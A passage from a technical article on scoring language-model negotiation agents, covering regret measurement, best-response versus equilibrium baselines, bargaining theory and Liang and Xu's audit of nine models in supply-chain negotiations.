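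The random draw of counterparts adds much more noise. In the two-buyer example, the ideal observer earns 100 or 54 in any one negotiation, and the agent that asks 105 and then 100 earns 90 or 0. The average difference is 32. Estimating it to within 2 with 95% confidence would take about 2,450 negotiations per policy if the buyers were drawn separately for each policy, or about 465 if both policies faced the same buyers. The per-move regrets add up to exactly 32 in every negotiation, because they depend on what the agent could know and not on which buyer appeared.

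Zhang and colleagues use such pairing to compare models. Every model faces the same 1,800 episodes, each with a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws, including the limits and the counterpart's type. They then take the difference between two models in each episode and average those differences. Pairing can't remove all the luck, because the negotiations diverge once the models make different offers.

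They run each episode once, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word. Hosted models can still answer the same prompt differently. If there are *m* scenarios with *r* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^{2}}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^{2}}{mr}$$

where *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is the variance between scenarios and *σ*<sub>r</sub>² the variance between runs of the same scenario. For a fixed total of *mr* negotiations, one run per scenario gives the most precise average. But a single run can't show whether a particular mistake would happen again. To find out, an evaluator can restore the history up to that point and sample the model's next move many times. The evaluator should average the regrets and not the prices, since offers of 95 and 105 average out to a perfect 100.

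Confidence intervals also have to account for links between episodes. Zhang and colleagues draw each set of hidden characteristics once and reuse it in three settings: an ordinary negotiation, one with a more urgent counterpart, and one in which no deal is possible. The 1,800 episodes therefore contain only 600 independent sets. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating the average on random resamples of the data, should draw all three linked episodes together. Otherwise, the interval for an overall average may be too narrow.

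Each of the three terms in the TERMS-Bench decomposition needs its own interval, preferably in units of utility. Percentages of the total gap are unstable when the gap is small, and they are undefined for the flawless agent, which has terms of 3 and −3 but a total gap of zero.

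## Best response or equilibrium: two kinds of ideal observer

A decision-theoretic ideal observer plays the seller's best response to a fixed model of the buyer. For example, the evaluator might set the bluffing rate at 0.1 or 0.5, then work out the seller's best prices. An equilibrium ideal observer instead derives the buyer's behaviour by assuming that the buyer also plays its best response to the seller. The same concession can score completely differently under the two baselines.

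### The two definitions

The earlier formula for the best policy already defines the decision-theoretic ideal observer. There the evaluator supplies the counterpart model, a rule *κ*<sub>t</sub> by which each type *t* responds to offers. For the equilibrium ideal observer, *κ* is part of the solution. Its policy belongs to a pair that satisfies two conditions at once:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{t} \mu(t)\,U(\pi,\kappa^{*}_t), \qquad \kappa^{*}_t \in \arg\max_{\kappa} U_t(\pi^{*},\kappa)\ \text{ for every } t$$

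where *μ*(*t*) is the prior, *U* is the agent's average utility, and *U*<sub>t</sub> is that of a counterpart of type *t*. Such a pair is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define as a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. The standard definition also assumes a common prior, a distribution of types that every player knows.

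So an equilibrium ideal observer plays a best response too. It differs only in facing a counterpart that does the same.

Bargaining needs a stricter condition than Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because such an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. In the two-buyer example, suppose every buyer vows to refuse any price above 10, so the seller asks 10. This is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. But if the seller asked 60 in the last round, a buyer with a limit of 100 would want to accept.

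A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out. At every point in the negotiation, including points that equilibrium play never reaches, each party's remaining plan must be the best one given its beliefs and the other party's plan. The beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies, but it doesn't apply after a zero-probability event. If every buyer accepts 60, for example, a refusal of 60 makes the formula divide zero by zero. The theory then allows a wide range of beliefs, so if a simulated buyer refuses 60 anyway, the agent's score depends on which belief the evaluator chose.

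### A buyer who foresees the cut

Suppose that buyers in the two-buyer example also count second-round gains at 0.9 of their face value and compare each offer with what they would get by waiting. Buyers with a limit of 60, and all buyers in the last round, still accept an offer that gives them no gain.

The solution starts from the last round, where the seller should ask 100 only if the probability of the high limit is above 0.6. Buyers with a limit of 60 refuse every higher price, so a refusal can't raise that probability. If *h* is 0.5, the probability is at most 0.5 after a refusal, and the seller will drop to 60 however often buyers bluff.

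A buyer with a limit of 100 can work this out. By waiting, it gets the item for 60 and gains 40, which is worth 36 in the first round. It therefore refuses any first price above 64. This leaves the seller with three options:

- If it asks more than 64, everyone waits and pays 60 in the second round, which is worth 54.
- If it asks 64, half the buyers pay at once and the rest pay 60 later, for an average of 32 + 27 = 59.
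- If it asks 60, everyone pays at once, and it earns 60.

Asking 60 at once is therefore the equilibrium.

| Prices when *h* is 0.5 | Earnings if buyers accept anything within their limit | Earnings if high-limit buyers foresee the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 100, then 60 | 77 | 54 |
| 64, then 60 | 59 | 59 |
| 60 at once | 60 | 60 |

An agent that opens at 60 has a regret of 17 when buyers accept any price within their limit, but none when buyers foresee the price cut. In the second case, an agent that asks 100 and then 60 has a regret of 6. The prior, the seller's utility and the protocol are the same in both cases.

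When *h* is 0.8, the high-limit buyers can't all respond to the first price in the same way in equilibrium. If they all paid 100 at once, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a low limit and cut the price to 60, so each of them would do better to refuse. If they all refused, the probability of a high limit would stay at 0.8 and the seller would ask 100 again, so they would have done better to accept a first price just below 100. Some must therefore bluff by refusing while others pay, which they will do only if both choices are equally good for them.

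For a first price between 64 and 100, that requires the seller to cut some of the time, which it will do only if holding and cutting earn the same amount. They do at the bluffing rate of 0.375 found earlier, where the posterior is 0.6. The equilibrium determines this rate, so an evaluator no longer has to assume it.

The seller's response has to keep the buyers indifferent between accepting and refusing as well. They gain 100 − *p* by accepting a first price *p*, and 36*q* on average by refusing, where *q* is the probability that the seller then cuts to 60. So *q* must be (100 − *p*)/36. The seller cuts 28% of the time after a refusal of 90, and *q* falls to zero as the first price rises to 100.

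Half of all buyers accept *p* (0.8 × 0.625), and the other half bring in an average of 60 each in the last round, or 54 after the discount. The seller therefore earns an average of 0.5*p* + 27, reaching 77 at a price of 100. Buyers must bluff at the same rate when the price is exactly 100, because otherwise the seller would earn more by asking slightly less. Asking 64 and then 60 would earn an average of 62. In equilibrium, the seller asks 100 and, after a refusal, asks 100 again.

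Scoring one move at a time can miss the loss a concession causes when buyers expect it. With the bluffing rate held at 0.375, a cut to 60 in the last round has zero regret, because 60 and 100 earn the same. But if buyers knew that the seller would cut, every high-limit buyer would refuse 100, and the seller would earn 54 instead of 77. To include this loss in the agent's score, an evaluator has to let the buyers respond to the agent's whole policy.

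### Kadane and Larkey, Harsanyi, and Raiffa

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probabilities in games as a player's degrees of belief. On this view, a player needs only a probability for each action the opponent might take, and can then maximise expected utility. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, Kadane and Larkey urged economists to investigate where those probabilities come from and to look to cognitive psychology for help.

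Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions*, argue that under this approach, when players move in turn, their best strategies need not form an equilibrium, neither player has to know the other's best choice, and backward induction still finds the best play. Others dispute all three claims. Under this approach, a seller who has watched many rich buyers immediately pay 100 should ask 100, even if *h* is 0.5 and an equilibrium buyer would refuse.

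John Harsanyi, whose 1967 papers introduced the modern treatment of hidden types, objected in his *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that ignoring equilibrium discards valuable information if the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought game theory should determine which probabilities a rational player ought to hold.

The two-buyer example supports him when *h* is 0.5. A buyer who knows this value and knows that the seller is rational can deduce that refusing will bring the price down to 60. A seller who expects rich buyers to pay 100 must therefore assume they haven't deduced this.

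Roger Myerson described a related difficulty in 1991, in a passage quoted in Banks's *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. To predict the buyer, the seller has to imagine what the buyer expects the seller to do, but that depends on what the seller should do, which is the original question. When *h* is 0.8, the reasoning is circular. If rich buyers pay at once, the seller should cut the price after a refusal. If they expect the cut, they should refuse, and if they all refuse, the seller should hold at 100. But if they expect the seller to hold, they have no reason to wait. Myerson concluded that a player in this position has to solve every player's problem simultaneously, and doing so here gives the bluffing rate of 0.375.

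Harsanyi's premise can be challenged. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, treats the rationality of other players as an empirical question, like their goals and beliefs. Even a player who is certain that the others are rational may not know what to do. Larrouy and Lecouteux use a game in which two players each get 3 if both choose A, and 1 if both choose B. If one chooses B and the other chooses A, the one who chose B gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and neither player can work out which to expect from mutual rationality alone.

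The economist Robert Aumann tried to reconcile the two sides by assuming a common prior and a shared belief that everyone is rational. But *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players* (2018) argues that the shared belief in rationality is equivalent to equilibrium play. If so, it isn't an independent reason to expect equilibrium play.

Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, also from 1982, took a more practical approach. Raiffa advised one side on its best course, using research into how the other side was likely to behave (Tsay and Bazerman, 2009, *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*). He thought game theory described a world of "impeccably rational, supersmart people", while real negotiators make mistakes. The field that grew out of his work, surveyed in *Negotiation Analysis*, generally doesn't assume common knowledge and puts less weight on finding a unique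 equilibrium.

The advice depends on an accurate description of the other side, and it may stop working if the other side learns of it. Raiffa's approach still suits scoring a language model, because the evaluator is grading one party and needs only an accurate description of the other. If the counterpart is a simulator with fixed rules, the evaluator has that description. Harsanyi's objection is then much weaker, because such a simulator may not be rational in his sense.

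### Common knowledge and competing equilibria

An equilibrium calculation assumes that both sides know the prior and know that the other side knows it. Suppose *h* is 0.5, but buyers think the seller believes it is 0.8. They expect the seller to hold, so high-limit buyers refuse 100 only 37.5% of the time. The seller earns 68.4 on average by asking 100 and then 60, but the equilibrium for *h* = 0.5 still prescribes asking 60 at once. The seller's belief about the buyers' limits is correct, and the equilibrium price is too low only because the buyers are wrong about what the seller believes.

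An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating the prior in both parties' prompts, as Liang and Xu (2026) did in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to audit language models against a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. But a model given the prior may still fail to use it, or may play as if the other model will not. Kwon's *Behavioral Players in a Game* shows that games between fully rational players and players with behavioural limitations require the players to have different priors, and a modified definition of equilibrium. A fully rational ideal observer facing an imperfect language model is playing such a game.

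A game may also have many equilibria. In a model that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson published in 1983, a buyer and a seller each name one price at the same time. If the bid is at least the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with limit *c* and a buyer with limit *v* name prices that rise in a straight line with their limits:

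$$s(c) = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad p(v) = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

The buyer's rule follows from weighing the effects of a slightly higher bid. The higher bid wins a few more trades, each worth about *v* − *p*, but it also raises the price by half the increase in every trade the buyer would have made anyway. Asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, so the gain and the loss balance when *v* − *p* = (*p* − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula above. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

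There is also an equilibrium for every price *x* between 0 and 1. Buyers willing to pay *x* bid *x*, sellers willing to accept *x* ask *x*, and everyone else names a price that prevents a trade. No one gains by naming a different price if the others follow these strategies.

| Equilibrium | Asking price of a seller with a limit of 0.4 | Bid of a buyer with a limit of 0.8 | Share of possible gains realised |
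|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line rules | 0.52 | 0.62 | 84% |
| Single price of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Single price of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Single price of 0.1 | 1 (no trade) | 0.10 | 27% |

If this seller follows the straight-line rule and meets a buyer who expects a single price of 0.5, the two miss a deal with a surplus of 0.4. Each has played an equilibrium strategy correctly, but the strategies belong to different equilibria. An evaluator who penalises the seller for asking 0.52 or 0.70 is penalising it for choosing the wrong convention. The evaluator could pick the equilibrium with the largest total gains, but the counterpart may play a different one.

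### Two theories of firmness

Even small changes in the rules can change whether a seller should concede in equilibrium. When *h* is 0.8, the two-round seller can hold its price at 100 because a refusal in the last round ends the negotiation. If the seller can always make another offer, it can't credibly hold that price.

With no deadline and the same discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium prices are 64 and then 60, and the seller earns 62 instead of 77. If the seller opens at 100, rich buyers know that it will ask 64 next. Waiting for that price is worth 0.9 × 36 = 32.4 to them, so they refuse anything above 67.6. At 67.6, half of all buyers would accept, which leaves the posterior at 0.6, and the seller would earn 60.8 on average, less than the 62 it earns by opening at 64.

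Faster offers weaken the seller further. If each round of delay reduces the gain by only 1%, the opening price falls to 60.4. This result is known as the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a seller who can't commit to a high price ends up charging close to the lowest price any buyer would pay. So a language model that concedes almost immediately may be playing its equilibrium strategy.

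Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul reached a different result in 2000 by allowing a small chance that each party is obstinate and will never give in. Flexible parties then have a reason to imitate obstinate ones. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and each demands 60. The one that gives in gets 40, so each would gain 20 if the other gave in first. If a day's delay reduces the value of a share by 1%, a party that could take 40 now loses 0.4 by waiting a day. It is willing to wait only if the other party has at least a 2% chance of giving in each day, because 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

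The probability that a party is obstinate therefore grows by about 2% with each day that passes without a concession. It takes about 230 days to rise from 1% to certainty, and about 115 days from 10%. In equilibrium, both parties must reach certainty at the same moment, because a flexible party gives in as soon as it is sure that the other never will. If one starts at 1% and the other at 10%, the first has to catch up immediately, so it gives in at the start with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't give in then, the probability that it is obstinate jumps from 1% to 10%.

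A party with a slightly more stubborn reputation should hold firm and will usually win immediately, whereas under the Coase conjecture a seller should lower its price immediately. To choose between these baselines, an evaluator needs to know whether the counterpart thinks the agent might never concede, and a prior over reservation prices doesn't include that information. This matters for language models because anyone can query a public model repeatedly and learn how easily it concedes.

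### Simulator quirks and buyers who learn

Best responses avoid these problems because the evaluator specifies the counterpart's behaviour, but they reward the agent for exploiting any oddity in that specification. Suppose a simulated buyer always refuses the first offer and then accepts any price within its limit, provided the seller has cut its price by at least 30%. When *h* is 0.8, the best response is to open at 143 or more and then drop to 100. This earns 72, while asking 100 and then 60 earns 54. An agent that didn't guess the programmer's rule would lose 18 for reasons unrelated to its judgment of evidence.

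A model trained against a fixed opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's quirks. The seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained against a fixed buyer reached an average price above that buyer's limit. A decision-theoretic ideal observer would exploit the same weakness, although few real buyers have it.

A best response also depends on the counterpart staying the same. When *h* is 0.5, suppose that a fraction *λ* of the high-limit buyers have learned to wait for the cut. Asking 100 and then 60 then earns

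$$50(1-\lambda) + 27(1+\lambda) = 77 - 23\lambda$$

Asking 100 and then 60 beats asking 60 at once as long as fewer than 74% of the high-limit buyers have learned to respond to it. The agent's prices could therefore be excellent in its first week on a marketplace and poor a month later. An evaluator can test for this by scoring a policy twice, against the original buyers and against buyers who have learned to respond to it. Asking 100 and then 60 scores 77 against the original buyers and 54 against those who have learned, while asking 60 at once scores 60 against both.

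### Bounded reasoning and mixed populations

Level-*k* models assume that people reason about each other for only a few steps. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

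The paper gives the example of a secret-bid auction between two people for a rare book. Daphne, a level-2 bidder, values the book at $175. She thinks her rival will bid 90% of his own value, and she estimates that value at between $140 and $200, with $170 most likely. The paper gives her best bid as $161.67, but the distribution it states for the rival's bids implies about $156. Either way, her choice of bid doesn't depend on her rival knowing what she believes.

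When *h* is 0.5 in the two-buyer example, a level-0 buyer accepts any price within its limit, so a level-1 seller asks 100 and then 60. A level-2 buyer refuses first prices above 64, so a level-3 seller asks 60 at once, which is the equilibrium price. A seller does best by reasoning exactly one level above its buyers. If it asks 60 when facing level-0 buyers, it earns 17 less than a level-1 seller would. When *h* is 0.8, the strategies never settle as the level rises, because they follow the circle that Myerson described.

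An evaluator who doesn't know how the counterpart reasons can assign a probability to each way it might reason. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty" and treat it separately from uncertainty about the opponent's goals and resources. The decision-theoretic ideal observer plays the best response to this mix of possibilities. If half of the high-limit buyers accept at once and half foresee the price cut, asking 100 and then 60 earns 65.5 on average. This standard seems the most defensible when the counterpart is another language model, if the evaluator estimates the proportions from that model's actual play.

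An agent from October 2026 shows how hard it is to combine the two approaches in practice. Arnold (2026) built it for the GLEE Competition and describes it in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*. Agents in the competition bargain, negotiate prices and try to persuade one another. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with every round.

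For these games, the agent used a formula that Ariel Rubinstein derived in 1982 for players who know each other's discount factors and have no deadline. The proposer offers the responder exactly what the responder could get by waiting. If *x* is the agent's share when it proposes and *y* is the opponent's share when the opponent proposes, then 1 − *x* = *δ*<sub>opp</sub>*y* and 1 − *y* = *δ*<sub>me</sub>*x*, which gives

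$$x = \frac{1-\delta_{opp}}{1-\delta_{me}\,\delta_{opp}}$$

When both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. A more patient opponent leaves it with less.

Arnold's agent doesn't know the opponent's discount factor, so it starts with several candidates. It compares each offer with the one the formula predicts for each candidate, and gives more weight to the candidates that fit. This works if the opponent bargains roughly as the formula assumes. Against an erratic opponent, a single demand moved the agent's estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. For an agent with a factor of 0.9, that change would reduce its demand from 69% of the sum to 47%. Arnold made the agent update more cautiously, which cut its average error after three consistent offers from a rational simulated opponent from 0.053 to 0.023.

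The price negotiations used a time-based concession formula instead of an equilibrium. In these negotiations, the agent treats every outright refusal as proof that the offered price is beyond the opponent's limit. This inference is correct if the buyer accepts any price within its limit, but a strategic buyer may be bluffing. In the two-buyer equilibrium at *h* = 0.8, 60% of the buyers who refuse 100 could have paid it.

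It is unclear how much the opponent modelling helped. When Arnold replaced the agent's estimates with fixed assumptions in simulations against 11 kinds of opponent, the agent's average score went from 0.238 to 0.234 in bargaining and from −0.251 to −0.262 in negotiation, both within the noise. Arnold designed these opponents and didn't measure the effect in live games. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams, with a peak rating slightly below the field's median in bargaining and above it in negotiation.

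Arnold reports that policies optimal under their own assumptions often lost to live opponents, and added rules to limit the losses. For example, the agent keeps its bargaining demands between 30% and 70% of the sum. In price negotiations, it accepts a profitable offer once the opponent stops changing its offer. This price rule prevents some needless walk-outs, but an opponent that discovered it could get its price by repeating the same offer.

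## Auditing language models against an equilibrium

The fullest test of language models against an equilibrium standard is Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

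Demand varies around its average, and unsold units are worthless. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. A high-demand buyer expects to sell 76 of its 80 units, which creates a surplus of $2,161, and a low-demand buyer expects to sell 36 of its 40, for a surplus of $961.

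The prompts give both sides the profit formulas, the prior and both discount factors, but no instructions on which contract to offer or how to update beliefs. The discount factors for the buyer and seller, in that order, are (0.9, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.4). In the main test of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The other negotiations paired different models or changed part of the setup.

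### Why equilibrium bargaining ends within two rounds

*Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015) provides the standard, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game. If both sides knew the demand, they would agree in the first round on the split given by Rubinstein's formula, a result that *Information Bargaining* (2025) also describes. In Liang and Xu's settings, private information delays agreement by at most one round, because the buyer's first move reveals its demand.

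Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller opens by asking $3,537 for 80 units. A high-demand buyer makes $1,023 by accepting. If it refused and posed as a low-demand buyer, it could get 40 units for $1,655 in the next round. It would sell all 40 and make $745, but the delay would reduce that to $670, so it accepts the opening offer. A low-demand buyer would lose money on 80 units, so it refuses and offers $1,655 for 40 in round two. That gives the seller exactly what it could get by waiting, so the seller accepts.

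When the buyer opens, the size of its order reveals its demand, and the two sides agree at once. A high-demand buyer that posed as a low-demand one would gain $239 by selling all 40 units instead of 36, but it would lose its share of the other $1,200 of surplus. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, that share is 16%, or $188, so the buyer would gain by posing. In equilibrium, a low-demand buyer prevents this by ordering about 38 units instead of 40, so that a high-demand buyer no longer gains by copying its contract. Agreement takes 1 round when the buyer opens and an average of 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall.

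Feng and colleagues solved only the version in which the seller opens. Liang and Xu derived the buyer-first equilibrium themselves, and half of the main test depends on it. They proved that this equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one.

Their formulas also assume no deadline, although they told the models that bargaining would stop after ten rounds. The deadline matters most when both sides are patient. If both sides know the demand and have discount factors of 0.9, a ten-round limit cuts the opening side's share from 53% to 34%, because the other side would make the last offer. The two sides would still agree immediately, so the deadline casts more doubt on the predicted split than on the predicted speed of agreement. Averaging over who opens largely cancels the error in the split.

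### What the models did

Liang and Xu grouped the models into each provider's flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline. The table shows how each model did against copies of itself. The surplus columns show percentages of the largest possible surplus.

| | Deals reached | Average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
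| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Before discounting, the models lost less than 5% of the surplus, mostly by agreeing on the wrong quantity. They lost far more to discounting. The flagships found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, so the two groups performed almost equally after discounting. More reasoning doesn't always slow bargaining. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, its negotiations shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53.

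The prompts forbade loss-making deals, in which at least one side accepts a negative expected profit. Such deals occurred in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. These were the two oldest models and the only two without a reasoning mode. In one example, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and expected a small profit. It would have broken even only by selling all 40, and its actual expected loss was $239.

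Buyers who opened ordered about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, close to the equilibrium quantities. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average. Liang and Xu interpret this as an offer aimed at average demand, although a mixture of larger and smaller orders could produce the same average. An order of 60 would waste about $366 of surplus with either type of buyer. The two sides corrected most of this in later offers, and final orders averaged 74 units when demand was high and 41 when it was low. Poor opening offers from sellers don't explain the overall delay, because negotiations took about three rounds whichever side opened.

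### Who got the surplus

When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also paired the flagship models with one another to separate each model's strength as a buyer from its weakness as a seller. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus before discounting and the average number of rounds.

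| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini-3-Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38%, 2.68 rounds | 54%, 3.80 rounds | 59%, 4.13 rounds |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43%, 2.79 rounds | 54%, 3.31 rounds | 61%, 4.70 rounds |
| Qwen3-Max | 66%, 2.24 rounds | 79%, 2.35 rounds | 91%, 3.75 rounds |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Max took the largest share as a buyer against every seller and the smallest share as a seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model against other providers, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer while Qwen3-Max averaged 60%. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's average excludes purchases from itself. When both bought from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max took a slightly larger share than Gemini-3-Pro.

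The difference between OpenAI and Google is less certain. Liang and Xu report that the order of the three providers stayed the same when they removed the messages and left only numerical offers, but their results for individual models contradict this. Without messages, the buyer's share averages about 52% for OpenAI's models and 46% for Google's, which reverses their order. Most of the change comes from GPT-4o-mini, for which the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64%.

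Other settings also change the split. When Liang and Xu doubled the resale price to $120, the average buyer's share for OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 53%. In the haggling experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.2's average price slightly favoured the buyer when both sides knew both limits, whereas in the supply-chain setting it favoured the seller. A firm that chose GPT-5.2 as its seller because of the supply-chain result could therefore do worse than it expected in another kind of negotiation.

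### Slow agents and slow counterparts

Every model in this study bargained with another language model, not the rational counterpart that the equilibrium assumes. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller demands 70% of a known surplus. The buyer's equilibrium strategy is to refuse and propose keeping 53%. If the seller refuses that offer, bargaining reaches a third round even though the buyer has followed the equilibrium strategy. Scoring models by the number of rounds would therefore penalize the buyer as well as the seller for the seller's mistake.

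Waiting may also be the best response. If the buyer has good reason to expect an even split two rounds later, waiting is worth 40.5% of the surplus, compared with 30% for accepting now. In the flagship results, delay depended heavily on the counterpart. GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds to sell to a copy of itself and 4.13 to sell to Qwen3-Max, although the equilibrium target for both pairings is 1.25.

Some refusals are mistakes even against a slow counterpart. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 should accept any offer worth more than 40% of the available surplus, because getting the whole surplus a round later would be worth only 40% of it now. An evaluator could search the transcripts for refusals of such offers without assuming anything about the seller's strategy.

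The models' splits were also closer to even than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, buyers took 40% of the surplus before discounting, compared with a predicted 13%. When the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, buyers took 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. The prompts may have contributed by telling both sides that the proposer gets the larger share, which isn't true in equilibrium if the proposer is much less patient.

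A patient seller may be right to offer more than the equilibrium share if its counterpart would reject a smaller offer. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) starts from equilibrium demands but adjusts them for the opponents it expects. It offers at least 26% to opponents identified as AI agents and 37% to people. In the equilibrium of Liang and Xu's game, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 would get about 6% from a patient seller who made the first offer and knew the buyer's demand.

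A larger share doesn't necessarily leave an impatient buyer better off if it comes later. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 per round, 40% of the surplus in round three is worth only as much as 6% in round one. In equilibrium, the same buyer would have received 16% immediately if it had made the first offer.

### When delay costs nothing

These losses from delay depend entirely on the discount factors in the prompts. Liang and Xu describe the discounted results as a stress test and warn against treating the losses as estimates of real losses, since a round between two language models takes only seconds.

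Average length rose from 3.39 rounds in the 540 negotiations where both discount factors were 0.9 to 4.02 rounds in another 540 without any mention of discounting. The models still captured about 95% of the surplus before discounting. The three providers kept the same order in the buyer's share, and loss-making deals remained concentrated among the baseline models. Neither side loses anything by waiting when there is no discounting, so the extra rounds did no harm and theory no longer predicts a unique split.

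The models responded to the cost of delay. Their negotiations were shortest, at 2.63 rounds, when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4. This is a change in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the negotiations were short enough.

A firm can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. Liang and Xu tested this with a true factor of 0.9 for both the firm and its counterpart. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers when the prompts gave them a lower factor. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the true one. The counterpart also saw the false factor, so in equilibrium a lower one would reduce the buyer's share. Liang and Xu chose the best factor after seeing the results, so the estimated gains are probably too high. Still, the buyers' results are further evidence that these models weren't playing the equilibrium.

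### Scoring the same results by best response

The finding about loss-making deals would still hold under a best-response standard. Refusing always earns at least zero, so an agent that cares only about profit makes a mistake by accepting an expected loss, whoever the counterpart is. The waste from wrong quantities would also remain, but it could be attributed only to the pair, since a seller may sensibly accept an order of 70 units from a high-demand buyer that won't agree to 80.

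Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller would probably also remain. When selling to GPT-5.2, it averaged $467 in profit, while Gemini-3-Pro averaged $843 and GPT-5.2 averaged $926. The other two sellers took only about half a round longer, which reduces the value of their profit by roughly 5% at a discount factor of 0.9 and around a third at 0.4. Qwen3-Max could therefore have earned more against the same buyer by bargaining as they did. This comparison gives a minimum estimate of its regret without a best-response calculation.

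The conclusions that the models bargain too slowly and split the surplus too evenly would not carry over to a best-response score without a model of each counterpart. A model can also earn more than another yet score worse on distance from the equilibrium. Among the flagships buying from other providers' models, Gemini-3-Pro's share was furthest from the equilibrium, at 21.5 percentage points above it, while GPT-5.2's was 9.5 points above. But when each bought from the other, Gemini-3-Pro made $845 and GPT-5.2 made $691. Gemini-3-Pro also took a round longer to buy, so a best-response score would have to weigh its extra profit against the cost of the delay.

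## How the score depends on the assumed prior

Both kinds of ideal observer need a prior, and changing it can change whether a concession counts as a mistake. An evaluator therefore has to know whose prior a score depends on and how much that prior could change without changing the assessment.

### Three priors

A single test can involve three different priors:

- The generating prior is the distribution from which the simulator or the market draws counterparts.
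- The agent's prior is what the agent believes about counterparts before the bargaining starts, either because the prompt states it or because of its training.
- The scoring prior is the one the evaluator gives the ideal observer.

In Liang and Xu's main test, half the buyers had high demand. The prompts stated this share and the equilibrium assumed it, so the true prior, the baseline's prior and the model's prior all matched if the model believed its prompt. In TERMS-Bench, the reference policy uses the simulator's own distribution, but the agent has to rely on its own expectations. These may be far off, since no deal is possible in a third of the episodes. Zhang and colleagues also use an unusually large share of aggressive types in one of the hidden counterpart families.

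If the generating and scoring priors differ, an agent can look better than ideal. In the two-buyer example, suppose the bluffing rate is 0.5 and the buyer has refused 100 with one round left. With a scoring prior of *h* = 0.5, the ideal observer cuts to 60. But if 80% of the buyers can actually pay 100, an agent that holds at 100 earns 66.7 on average. That is 6.7 more than the ideal observer earns, so the agent's regret, measured from actual earnings, is −6.7.

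If the evaluator calculates regret from the scoring prior instead, the same move has a regret of 26.7. This calculated regret can't be negative, because the ideal observer's move is by definition the best under that prior. Comparing it with actual earnings can therefore reveal a bad prior that the calculation alone would hide. Negative regret measured from actual earnings can also have other causes, such as an approximate reference policy or an agent with extra information.

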